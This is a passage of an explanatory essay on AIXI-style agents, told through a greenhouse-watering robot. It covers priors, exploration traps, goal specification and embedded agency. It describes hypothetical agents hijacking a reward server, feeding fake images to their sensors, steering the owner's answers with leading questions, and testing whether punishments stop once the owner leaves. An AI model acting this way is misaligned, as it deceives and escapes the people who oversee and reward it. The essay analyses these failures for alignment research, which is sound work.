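At h = 1/6, trying B is worth 0.5m − 1/3, which is less than 0.5m for every m. A longer horizon gives the robot more time to gain from B, but it also increases the reward lost in the trap, and at this weight the two effects cancel. A robot with h of at least 1/6 never tries B, however long its horizon, so it never gets the evidence that could lower h.

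### Priors that are safe for prediction and bad for action

The same three weights would cause a predictor little loss. Suppose the owner works the valves and B in fact gives 1. The robot incurs about 2.6 bits of log loss the first time she opens B, and none after that. If the robot works the valves, it loses 0.5 of reward every hour forever, although every prediction it makes about its own future is correct. The error bound for prediction still holds, but it covers only what the robot sees, which depends on the robot's actions.

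Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a general version of this. Take any computable policy π, such as "open A every hour". Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the universal mixture ξ while the agent follows π, and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Then mix the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

This ξ′ is again a universal mixture, so some choice of prior weights produces it. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so experience doesn't change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, the normalized weights are 100/101 for ν and 1/101 for ξ. A policy's value is its expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Deviating from π is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most 1/101 under ξ′. The agent therefore keeps following π as long as the expected value of doing so is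 above 0.01.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior and give examples of its effects. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π is a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI with this prior also gets a third right, while random guessing would get half. When AIXI chooses among slot machines with fixed odds, the prior can keep it forever on any machine that pays something. An agent that looks only one step ahead succeeds at predicting bits, because a threat about later rewards can't influence it.

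The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine can affect prediction. Leike and Hutter show that no such theorem holds for AIXI. They estimate that the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs only about −log₂ ε extra bits to run an ordinary universal machine, which is about 7 bits for ε = 0.01. Switching to the dogmatic machine therefore adds at most about 7 bits to a predictor's total log loss, but it can keep an agent on one policy forever.

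They also construct an indifference prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. It comes from a machine that uses the first m bits of each program as a key to scramble the agent's actions before the rest of the program receives them. Since all keys are equally probable, "open" and "shut" lead to the same distribution of percepts for the whole lifetime. Every policy is therefore optimal, and only the tie-breaking rule determines what the robot does.

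One can object that nobody would choose such machines, which Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural. The machine for the indifference prior certainly is unnatural, because it has no program of m bits or fewer and has to change whenever m does. The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude by a general rule. We could require that it and some standard machine can each run the other with a short interpreter, but an ordinary machine can imitate the dogmatic one using an interpreter whose length depends mainly on the length of π, and "open A every hour" is very short. The choice of standard machine would also be arbitrary. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to avoid a standard by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, and found that no stable weighting exists.

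The two-valve robot can stop exploring even without a contrived machine. It does so whenever the program for "B ends everything" is as short as the program for "B always gives 1". Nobody knows how often this happens on a plain machine with realistic programs. It seems plausible that real traps usually take more code than ordinary outcomes, but none of the theorems implies this.

### The claims that AIXI is optimal

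Hutter argued in 2003 that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, partly on the basis of two results he had proved a year earlier in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. The first is that, for any set of environments, an agent that maximizes expected reward under a mixture of them is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The second is about self-optimizing policies, whose average reward approaches the best possible in every environment in the set. If such a policy exists for a set, the mixture agent is also self-optimizing.

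Some sets of environments do allow a self-optimizing policy, such as the ergodic Markov decision processes. In these, the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action, and the agent can always get from any state to any other, so there are no traps. Leike points out that even there the agent's horizon has to keep growing, because with a bounded horizon a dogmatic prior can still keep it following the same policy. The set of all computable environments allows no self-optimizing policy, so the second result doesn't apply to AIXI in the setting for which Hutter designed it.

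Hutter conjectured that AIXI would still become optimal in a weaker sense. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong and a weak sense of becoming optimal. Both compare the value of the agent's policy from now on with the value of the best policy from the same point. The strong sense requires the gap between these values to shrink to zero, while the weak sense requires this only of the gap's average over time, so the agent may explore forever if it does so less and less often. Laurent Orseau had refuted Hutter's conjecture in 2010 by showing that AIXI need not be optimal even in the weak sense.

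1. Take a world μ in which A always gives 0.5 and opening B starts a test. The test gives no reward for nearly the whole effective horizon, and a later test covers an even larger share of it.
2. Suppose AIXI ran such tests infinitely often. At the start of a late test, the true value of its policy would be close to zero. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, so its own estimate would also have to approach zero.
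3. But μ keeps a positive weight in the mixture, and in μ the agent could get 0.5 by staying with A. Its estimate can therefore never fall below half that weight. This is a contradiction, so AIXI runs a last test at some time t₀.
4. Now take a second world that matches μ until t₀, but in which a test started later leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI has the same experiences in both worlds, so it stays with A, and its value is ½ below the optimum from then on.

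Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". An example adapted from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows how quickly it can set in. Suppose that with probability ½ valve B never works. Otherwise it starts to give a reward of 1 at some hour i, with a prior probability of 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) for each i. Valve A gives 0.5 and γ is 0.9. In hour 0, B already works with probability ¼, so a test is clearly worthwhile. If a test in hour 100 fails, the probability that B will ever work falls to 1/103. A working B would give 5 more than A in discounted reward, so another test gains at most 5/103, or about 0.05, and gives up about 0.5. The robot therefore never tests again, which is the right decision by its own probabilities, but it won't find out if the owner repairs the valve in hour 200.

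In 2015, Leike and Hutter showed that Pareto optimality can't be used to compare policies, because every policy has it in the class of all computable environments. Suppose policy σ is at least as good as π in every environment and better in some. Then the two choose different actions after some history. One computable environment reproduces this history and afterwards gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. In that environment π does better than σ, which contradicts the assumption. A robot that never opens a valve is therefore Pareto optimal, and so is one that opens valves at random.

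*From AGI to ASI* treats AIXI as the upper bound of Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's expected reward over all computable environments. AIXI gets the top score by definition, because the measure weights environments by the same universal prior that AIXI uses to choose its actions. If the measure and the agent use different universal machines, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. With some machines, a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine.

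AIXI still has one useful guarantee, which is that its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value while it follows that policy. The owner could rely on the robot's forecast of how the tomatoes will do under its care, but not on its estimate that other ways of watering would be worse.

### Adding exploration, and what it costs

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, adds exploration to AIXI. When it expects to learn more than a threshold amount about its environment, it explores for a whole effective horizon. Otherwise it acts like AIXI. The threshold falls over time. BayesExp is optimal in the weak sense for any choice of machine, provided that the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

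Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is simpler. The agent draws one environment at random by its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. The robot with the 12-bit trap program would never try B as AIXI. Under Thompson sampling, each draw has a 1/6 chance of selecting the program on which B gives 1, and the robot then opens B. After ten draws, the chance that it has tried B is about 84 percent. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between this method and the best policy shrinks to zero in every environment of the class, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* names the method as a remedy for AIXI's bad priors.

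Thompson sampling can lose reward even where nothing irreversible can happen. In an example from Leike, the first of many levers always gives slightly less than 1, exactly one of the others gives 1, and the rest give 0. With a hundred candidates for the best lever, Thompson sampling pulls about fifty on average before it finds it. If the first lever gives 0.999, Thompson sampling gives up that reward dozens of times to gain 0.001 on each later pull. AIXI stays with the first lever unless it plans very far ahead.

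Traps are a more serious problem. In the valve example, the robot with Thompson sampling will almost certainly open B at some point, and if the trap program is the true one, it never gets another reward. The theorem still holds, because every policy is worth 0 once the robot is in the trap, so its own policy is as good as the best. For this reason, *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of these agents, recommends treating asymptotic optimality with some skepticism. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) constructs an agent called Inq that is optimal in the strong sense if its horizon is bounded. An earlier proof showed that no deterministic policy can achieve this, but it doesn't apply to Inq, which explores at random. The paper points out that an agent that destroys itself in the first step would meet the same standard.

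More careful methods of exploration are dangerous too. An agent that becomes optimal in every computable environment has to keep testing actions it has reason to fear, since any of them might be the best one. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that such agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. AIXI may avoid this fate because it can decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, the same behavior that keeps it from being asymptotically optimal in Orseau's proof.

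No rule can remove the conflict entirely. Suppose that in one world, opening valve A in the first hour gives a reward of 1 every hour forever and opening B gives 0 forever, while in another world the valves are swapped. Regret is how much less reward an agent collects than the best policy would have. Whichever valve the robot opens first, its regret over m hours is m in one of the two worlds. In the 2016 paper on Thompson sampling, the guarantee that regret per hour shrinks to zero requires recoverability, which means that an agent that has acted badly so far can switch to the best policy and regain nearly all of the lost value. A greenhouse can mostly recover from a missed watering, but not from a burst main or a bed of dead plants.

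Someone else can do some of the exploring. Hutter's self-optimizing theorem also covers histories produced by a different policy, and Leike reads it as showing that AIXI learns enough to act optimally if that policy explores enough. The owner could run both valves herself for a season and give the robot the records before it takes its first action. Every program that predicted a disaster from an action she took safely would then start with a weight of zero. This doesn't help with an action that is too dangerous to try even once. The robot's choice then depends on the weight its prior gives to the trap.

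## Goals: saying what the agent should achieve

Suppose the robot now knows its greenhouse perfectly and always picks the action with the highest expected total reward. The owner sets each reward by looking at the plants, but the AIXI formula contains only the resulting number.

The owner connects the robot to her home network so that it can download weather forecasts. The numbers from her phone pass through a server on the same network, and one command on this server would set the reward to 1 permanently. Careful watering earns a reward of about 0.7 an hour. Over the 2,160 hours (90 days) until harvest, the command would yield about 648 more reward than the best gardening, whatever happened to the tomatoes.

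Better learning does not prevent this. A program that computes the reward from the owner's opinion of the plants and one that computes it from what the server sends make the same predictions until someone runs the command. After that, only the second predicts correctly. An agent that understands how its reward is delivered therefore has more reason to interfere with the delivery than one that doesn't. Yudkowsky (2015) lists seizing control of a reward signal among the problems for which AIXI is the standard example.

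### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would do this. They split the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box", which stands for any means by which an agent can change its own inputs. At each step t the agent's action has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program dₜ for the box. If the inner environment puts out oₜᵉ, the agent observes

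oₜ = dₜ(oₜᵉ)

At first the box copies its input. The inner environment can't read dₜ, so no owner inside it can notice the tampering and react. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that all plan like AIXI but maximize different things.

The reinforcement-learning agent maximizes reward, and the reward is part of its observation, so it programs the box to output a reward of 1. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r̄ its expected reward without the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would otherwise get full reward in every world without a box. The first value exceeds the second when

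P > 1/(2 − r̄)

For r̄ = 0.7, this is about 77 percent. The robot would probably act at a much lower probability, because the derivation makes every assumption in favor of honesty. If a failed attempt loses only one hour's reward of 0.7, with 2,160 hours left, trying raises the robot's expected reward once it puts the chance of success above about 0.11 percent.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations satisfy a fixed test, and each step of delay halves that value. If the test is a single image full of ripe tomatoes, the agent can produce the image in the box in one step, while growing the tomatoes takes l steps, so it uses the box once P exceeds 2^(1−l). That threshold is 1/512 if growing them takes ten steps, and practically zero if it takes a whole season.

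The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. A real camera produces noise and surprises, so this agent programs the box to output something predictable, such as a black image every hour.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate environments as possible. It learns nothing about the inner environment from a box that outputs what the agent wrote into it, so the optimal version won't use the box consistently. Ring and Orseau conclude that this is the only one of the four agents that behaves as designed. If it were tending a garden, though, it might let a bed die of thirst to learn how the plants wilt.

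Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments rather than strict proofs, and they show the last one only for an agent that already knows its environment. The first three arguments are still hard to avoid, because each of these agents computes its score from its percepts alone. The reinforcement-learning agent can leave the rest of its observations untouched, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents replace what they see and so stop observing their environment. Ring and Orseau also argue that if the environment can alter the code of a reinforcement-learning agent with a box, the agent behaves like one that only wants to survive.

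### Utility over histories

The mildest repair replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function u that scores the complete history of actions and percepts:

aₖ = arg max_aₖ Σ_eₖ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ u(a₁e₁…aₘeₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

AIXI is the special case in which u adds up the rewards. Here u can be any function, and it is part of the agent's definition rather than an input. The owner could define u as the number of hours in which the moisture reading is between 40 and 60 and the image has at least 100,000 red pixels. The robot would then gain nothing from the command on the server.

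The robot can still interfere with the sensors. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, whose utility depends only on observations, does the same. The robot might find that short bursts from the left valve wet a few centimetres of soil around the sensor and leave the rest of the bed dry. It might also find a way to send itself last year's camera images over the network.

*A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a blog post that credits this formula to a writer called Anja, notes that u has a small advantage because it also takes the actions into account. The owner can subtract utility from any history in which the robot touches the camera feed. But the robot will exploit any gap in her list of forbidden tricks, so the list would have to be perfect. The percepts won't always reveal a trick she missed, because a good enough fake produces the same percepts as real tomatoes. The actions won't always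 reveal it either, since three short bursts from a valve may be a trick in one greenhouse and good irrigation in another.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) points out an advantage of defining an agent's utility function over percept sequences. The set of possible sequences stays the same even if the agent's whole picture of the world changes, so the function never loses its meaning. De Blanc still finds the approach unsatisfactory, because people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment, and percepts are only a proxy for those effects.

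### Utility over the world inside each program

The post on the AIXI variant proposes to score the world directly. Everything that happens in a candidate world follows from its program and the agent's actions, so u should take those two as its inputs. The mixture ξ is itself a sum over programs, which allows us to move u inside that sum:

aₖ = arg max_aₖ Σ_eₖ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ Σ_p u(p, a₁…aₘ) · 2^(−l(p))

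The last sum covers the programs p that print the percepts e₁…eₘ when given the actions a₁…aₘ. Suppose u is the share of healthy plants at harvest. In one program, proper watering leads to a share of 0.9, and replaying last year's images while the beds dry out leads to 0. Both plans produce images of healthy plants, but their utilities differ because u is calculated from the plants in the program, not the images. The post concludes that this agent is in no danger of deceiving itself with false inputs.

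The formula can also express goals about things no sensor can detect. Suppose the right valve feeds a pot behind the shelf, out of the camera's view. In a 100-bit program the water reaches the pot, and in a 103-bit program the pipe is blocked, but both print identical percepts for every sequence of actions. AIXI's choices therefore don't depend on which program is true. The difference does matter to an agent whose utility depends on whether the pot gets water, and that agent starts with odds of eight to one that the water arrives, because that program is three bits shorter.

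No observation will change those odds, because the two programs always predict the same observations. On another universal machine, the lengths might be reversed and the odds one to eight. For prediction, the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate, but its effect on these odds is permanent. How much this matters in practice depends on how often an owner cares about things that don't affect any percept. She would probably accept some uncertainty about one pot. But if the goal concerns people whom the agent will never observe, how the agent treats them could depend only on the choice of machine.

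An agent of this kind also needs a correct picture of the world. Bill Hibbard, who developed utility functions based on the agent's learned model of its environment, gives an example in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Averaging over all programs reduces this risk because the agent also considers worlds in which the object is a pistol.

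An agent with no last step may have no best policy. In a greenhouse version of the post's example, a tomato never spoils and keeps getting slightly better. Picking it on day n is worth 1 − 1/n, and never picking it is worth 0. The agent can always do better by waiting another day, so it waits forever and gets 0, although it could have come arbitrarily close to 1. The post offers two remedies. One is to require that u depend very little on actions in the distant future, which rules out this example and guarantees that a best policy exists. The other is for the agent to choose, on the first day, a policy whose expected utility is within a tiny amount ε of the limit, and then stick to it.

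### Finding wet soil in a program

To complete the formula, someone has to write a u that gives every program a value. In the greenhouse program from the first section, the moisture of the left bed was a number that went up by ten when the valve opened. If all programs had such a number in a known place, the owner could write u in terms of it. But another program might simulate the atoms in the greenhouse, and a third might compute quantum fields in which atoms appear only as patterns. A fourth might store everything in a compressed form in which no group of bits corresponds to the left bed.

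One could define the soil as wet if a moisture sensor placed in it would read above 40. To apply this definition, u has to find the sensor in the program, which is as hard as finding the soil. If u used the robot's own sensor, whose reading appears in the program's output, the goal would again be about percepts. A person is much harder to define than soil. For example, the definition would have to settle whether a program contains a person if it computes the movements of an actor's body but not the activity of his brain.

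Even if a hypercomputer could run every program and list its memory at every step, we would still need a rule for which bits mean wet soil. Choosing u also differs from choosing a universal machine, where any one machine will do. An arbitrary u would complete the definition too, but the resulting goal would be unrelated to tomatoes.

De Blanc calls the same problem an ontological crisis when it arises because an agent replaces its model of the world. In his example, an agent has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, and its goal would then have no meaning.

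De Blanc proposes translating the new model, O₁, into the old one, O₀. If a function φ assigns a state of O₀ to each state of O₁, then the old utility function u can score a new state s as u(φ(s)). De Blanc lets φ be uncertain, so that it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. He also requires that φ depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states, and that two nearly identical models get a nearly exact translation.

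De Blanc considers only models with finitely many states and searches for φ together with a translation ψ in the opposite direction. One can translate a state of the new model into the old model with φ, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back with ψ. This should give nearly the same probabilities as predicting the result directly in the new model. The same should hold when starting from the old model, and the two models should also predict nearly the same observations for the agent. De Blanc measures the differences by relative entropy and picks the φ and ψ that minimize their total.

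He tested this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places, it can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five places. De Blanc's search got stuck in several different solutions, and the best of ten runs produced this translation:

| New place | Old place it corresponds to |
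|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, each with a probability of about ½ |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The agent's utility is then 1 at the new right end and 0 everywhere else, which agrees with common sense. If the goal had been to stand on the third of the four old places, the same translation would send the agent to the fourth of the five new ones, which is at least defensible.

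De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and it would need more work to handle continuous models or new sensors. I think it also has a more basic limit, because the translation preserves predictions, while the owner's wishes may depend on a distinction the old model never needed to make. Suppose the old model has one state for "red tomatoes on the plant", and the new model has separate states for real and plastic tomatoes. The method may translate both into the one old state, and the old model has no information about which the owner meant.

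### Utilities without an upper limit

An owner who counts tomatoes might give each one a utility of 1, with no maximum. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proved that the expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined, so the action rule cannot choose between policies. The theorem assumes that every computable environment has a positive probability, and that these probabilities have a computable lower bound, such as 2 to the power of minus the program length. It also assumes that a program can find percept sequences with a guaranteed utility above any given number. If utilities are unbounded in the negative direction too, the expected utility is always undefined.

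The proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink.

1. Take any program that prints a number n. A few extra lines turn it into an environment that agrees with all the data so far and then delivers a utility of more than n.
2. Put these programs in a list, and let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j prints. B grows so fast that it overtakes every computable function infinitely often.
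3. The probabilities of the corresponding environments shrink no faster than a computable function allows.
4. Infinitely often, therefore, utility times probability is at least 1. A sum with infinitely many such terms has no finite value.

If "10¹⁰⁰ tomatoes appear next week" takes 50 more bits to describe than an ordinary future, its relative weight is about 10⁻¹⁵, and it adds about 10⁸⁵ tomatoes to the expected total. Longer programs add far more. The result holds for every policy and after any amount of data, so the robot has no basis for preferring an open valve to a shut one.

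De Blanc states the theorem for utility functions over percepts. He calls this perhaps the most questionable assumption in his paper, because it is like caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. The construction seems to also work for utility functions over worlds, as long as short programs can describe worlds with enormous numbers of tomatoes.

The usual solution is a bounded utility function, which the post on the AIXI variant assumes. If n tomatoes have utility n/(n + 1000), for example, a thousand tomatoes are worth ½ and no number is worth more than 1, so the 50-bit miracle adds at most 10⁻¹⁵ to the expected utility. AIXI avoids the problem in the same way when its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and its discount weights have a finite sum. But beyond some point, the agent hardly distinguishes a good result from one that is a thousand times larger, which seems harmless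 for tomatoes but is harder to accept if the utility function counts lives.

### Learning the utility function from evidence

If nobody can write u down, the agent might treat it as one more unknown. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent with a probability distribution over utility functions that it updates as its history h grows:

aₖ = arg max_aₖ Σ_eₖ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ [ Σ_u P(u | h) · u(h) ] · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ), with h = a₁e₁…aₘeₘ

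Suppose the owner wants either a large harvest, with probability 0.6, or good flavor, with probability 0.4. Heavy watering scores 1 for harvest and 0.2 for flavor, while light watering scores 0.5 and 0.6. Without asking her, the robot can expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 from heavy watering and 0.54 from light watering. If it can first ask her and get a reliable answer, it will choose the better method in each case and can expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. The formula therefore gives the robot a reason to ask, without a separate rule.

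The formula scores each future with the probabilities that the agent would have at the end of that future. *Value learners and wireheading* argues that such an agent can't deceive itself in the usual sense, because the rule P(u | h) is part of its definition, not a device in the world that it could reprogram. But the agent's actions do affect h, so a badly chosen rule lets it raise its score by making easily satisfied goals more probable.

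Suppose the rule takes the owner's answer at face value, and the robot can phrase its question so that she will always answer "harvest". A neutral question gives the robot an expected utility of 0.84. The leading question makes it certain of the harvest goal and raises its expected utility to 1, so it asks the leading question. A rule that treats the answer correctly as evidence removes this incentive. An answer she would have given regardless changes no probabilities, so the leading question gives an expected utility of only 0.68, and the robot prefers the neutral question.

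Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when agents have an incentive to steer their own learning in this way. He also constructs an "indifferent" agent that lacks this incentive, because any gain that comes merely from a change of goal is cancelled. In the example, the leading question would then be worth 0.84 too, so the robot would have no reason to ask it or to avoid it. The owner's true wish could therefore still get lost by accident.

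Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter applied the idea to the reward signal in 2016. Their agent treats each reward as evidence about the true utility function, and it may take only actions that would leave later rewards usable as such evidence. A reward of 0.7 from the phone is evidence of what the owner likes, but an endless row of 1s from a hijacked server is not, so the command that produces them would be forbidden. The designer must correctly specify how genuine rewards depend on the state of the world, which again requires describing that world.

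All these agents need a rule that connects what people do with what they want. Suppose the owner waters every day except Sunday. She may want dry soil on Sundays and act perfectly on that wish. She may want wet soil every day and forget on Sundays. She may even want the opposite of everything she does and consistently fail to get it. All three accounts fit her behavior exactly, so more observation of the same kind can't show which is true.

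Preferring short programs doesn't help either, and may make matters worse. An account in which she wants exactly what she does takes little more code than a description of her behavior. An account in which she has genuine wishes and realistic lapses must also specify which parts of her behavior are mistakes, so it tends to be longer. Someone has to add assumptions about human error, and those can't be checked the way a forecast can be checked against the weather. A person whose wishes change over time, or a couple who disagree about flavor, may also have no single utility function for the agent to find.

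### Defining a person's considered wishes

Another line of work tries to define a person mathematically and make the agent's goal whatever that person would conclude. The obvious tool is the universal prior. One records the owner's answers to a long series of questions, finds the shortest program that reproduces them, and treats its output for a new question as her answer.

Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warns that the shortest program that reproduces the owner's recorded answers may not be a description of her. Suppose the laws and starting conditions of a deterministic universe take 1,000 bits and finding the owner in it takes another 500, while describing her brain directly takes a billion. Solomonoff induction then gives far more weight to the 1,500-bit program. That program reproduces her answers by simulating the whole universe, so it doesn't give us a separate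 model of her, and it has no obvious place to insert a question that nobody asked her.

The second hazard comes from other agents. If an agent with far greater resources is simulating the owner, it can control what happens in the simulation, including the result of the experiment meant to define her. It might also work out that others will use her answers as a definition, and change those answers for its own benefit. Changing the measure of complexity or choosing a narrower model of computation may fix individual hazards, but no general solution seems close.

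*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) nevertheless builds a complete goal on this foundation. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal by describing a process that would find it, instead of stating it directly. In outline, the definition starts from a mathematical model of a person's brain and places that person in an imagined environment with practically unlimited time and computing power. She can think, consult copies of herself and run experiments until she writes down a utility function, which the agent's goal is to maximize. No physical computer could carry out this deliberation, but the agent doesn't have to. It can act on its best estimate of the result, as we can bet on a digit of π that nobody has computed.

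Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the underlying idea in one line:

U(w) = the rating that a person would give to world w once she had reflected on it under ideal conditions

An agent would then choose the action with the highest expected U. The page points out that "expected U, given an action" also needs a definition, and suggests leaving that to AI too.

Christiano claimed that his 2012 proposal was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an agent pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. It depends on the model of the brain, so it has the hazards he had described a few months earlier. It also relies on a person staying sane and well-meaning while she deliberates for longer than any human life. The environment could include safeguards, such as copies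 that check one another, but she has to design most of them once she is inside.

*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* objects to how the deliberation would choose among possible futures. An unrestricted search through all of them will find "siren worlds", which look irresistible on inspection but are terrible underneath. Truly good worlds may be more common, because a siren world needs extra machinery to hide its horrors and is therefore more complex. But the search picks the world that looks best, and a world designed only to look good can beat one that also has to be good. It would help if the deliberators settled for a world that is good enough, or examined its inner workings in detail, though examining it helps only as far as they can understand what they find.

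A commenter on *An argument against indirect normativity* warns that a distant attacker might take control of such an agent through blackmail. The commenter argues that other designs are also vulnerable, including any agent with a certain kind of decision theory, whatever its goal. If so, the problem lies more in the action rule than in this definition of the goal.

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual intervals, proposed in 2022 and developed in 2023, don't need a separate model of the brain. A person saves a file containing a very long random string, the question, and a week later saves a second file, the answer. To ask something else, the definition finds the first file inside a candidate program for the world, replaces its bits with the new question, runs the program for another week and reads the bits where the answer should be. The person may answer with another question, to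 be put to a new run of the week, so a long chain of weeks can allow a deliberation like the one in Christiano's proposal. The method relies on a short program for the whole universe reproducing the person's answers, which was a hazard in 2011.

The main objection to locating the file this way is that a sufficiently strange decoding rule can "find" any string in any program's memory, because the rule can contain the string itself. Leake responds by making the string long and preferring short decoding rules. If the file has eight billion random bits, a rule that contains it must be about eight billion bits long, while a rule that points to it might need only a few thousand. It is still unclear how to handle backup copies of the file, or how to find the answer if the new question leads the person to save it somewhere else. A simulated world made by someone else could also contain the same file.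 Still, its eight billion random bits make the file far easier to recognize than wet soil, which has no such identifier and can take countless forms in a program.

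## The agent as part of the world

The robot's computer sits on a shelf between the beds, under a hose. Suppose opening both valves at once sometimes bursts the hose and soaks the computer. AIXI assigns probabilities to the future percepts of an agent that keeps choosing actions, but a soaked computer may never choose another. This mismatch comes from the interaction loop itself, so a better prior or goal doesn't remove it.

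### What the boundary assumes

The Cartesian boundary amounts to three assumptions about the interaction loop:

1. Only the action aₖ passes from the agent to the environment. The heat and the delay of computing it make no difference to anything.
2. Only the percept eₖ passes back. Nothing else in the world reaches the computation.
3. The policy stays in force. The AIXI formula has a maximum in front of every future action up to aₘ, so a plan made today assumes that the same rule will pick the best action in hour 500, whatever happened in the 499 hours before.

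In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen, presses buttons and doesn't suspect that the game is simulating him.

The robot breaks all three assumptions. Its processor warms the air on the shelf, water can change its memory without any input from the camera, and its owner can install a faster processor or copy the program to a second robot. Demski and Garrabrant's survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that an agent inside its world needs models small enough to fit into the world they describe, and that it must reason about itself as made of parts that can change and conflict with one another.

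Damage to the valves or the camera causes no special difficulty. If the command "left" starts to open the right valve in hour 718, some program describes a greenhouse whose valves swap in that hour, and AIXI can learn it like any other. The same is true of much of the possible damage to the computer. Suppose the water leaves the computer issuing "both shut" every hour. AIXI's sum contains a program that ignores its input after the burst and continues as if every action were "both shut", and the robot gets exactly the percepts this program produces. Using this program, AIXI would wrongly describe itself as still choosing freely, but with choices that no longer have any effect. It would still forecast the rewards correctly. How well AIXI anticipates such damage therefore depends on how much weight these programs have before the robot has experienced any.

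### The anvil problem

Yudkowsky calls this worry the anvil problem, after an AIXI that is rewarded for experiments and drops an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. Rob Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* explains why one might expect this. So far AIXI has seen only ordinary percepts. A program that reproduces them but stops when the computer is destroyed needs an extra rule for stopping. A program without that rule reproduces the same percepts and is shorter, so AIXI gives it more weight and mostly expects ordinary percepts to continue after the computer is destroyed. Giving the programs a special output symbol for death doesn't help, because a program that first uses the symbol tomorrow is still longer than one that never uses it.

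Specialists in AIXI have replied that it needs no concept of death. Expecting an endless black image with the lowest reward leads to the same decision as expecting all observation to end, and AIXI gives some weight to every computable continuation, including black images. It may not know that an action is harmful before trying it, but neither would any other learner without evidence. An owner can supply that evidence as parents do, by giving a low reward whenever the robot comes near a danger. AIXI's reluctance to explore helps the owner, because a few bad experiences can make it avoid an action permanently.

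In the dialogue, a defender called Xia makes much the same case, and a character who speaks for Bensinger raises three objections. First, the robot would learn what its owner considers dangerous, so it would not fear a hazard that it expects her to overlook. Second, small, passing punishments teach it little about a loss that never ends. AIXI might suspect that the danger hides a large reward and test the idea once, unless it expected a punishment about as large as all the reward it could still earn. Third, AIXI would notice that the punishments come when a person's hand is near a button. Once its owner leaves the greenhouse, it has a good reason to check whether the punishments have stopped.

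Xia then proposes editing the prior to delete every program in which good rewards continue after a percept that signals imminent death. To do this, someone would have to list in advance every camera image the robot might see just before it is destroyed.

Bensinger's more basic point is that people who see others die of an injury apply the lesson to themselves because they take themselves to be the same kind of thing, whereas AIXI could watch any number of wet computers fail without concluding that water would destroy its own. A well-informed program in AIXI's sum would contain a physical model of the greenhouse, a rule for where in the model to read the percepts, and another for where to insert the actions. If the program reads the percepts from the processor's memory, it prints blanks after the burst, and an AIXI that relies on it leaves the second valve shut. But a program could equally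 read the percepts from the camera's cable and insert the actions into the wires to the valves. The camera and the valves survive the burst, so this program predicts that the robot will go on watering the tomatoes without a computer. Both programs reproduce the whole past, including the failure of every other computer, so their relative weights depend only on their lengths.

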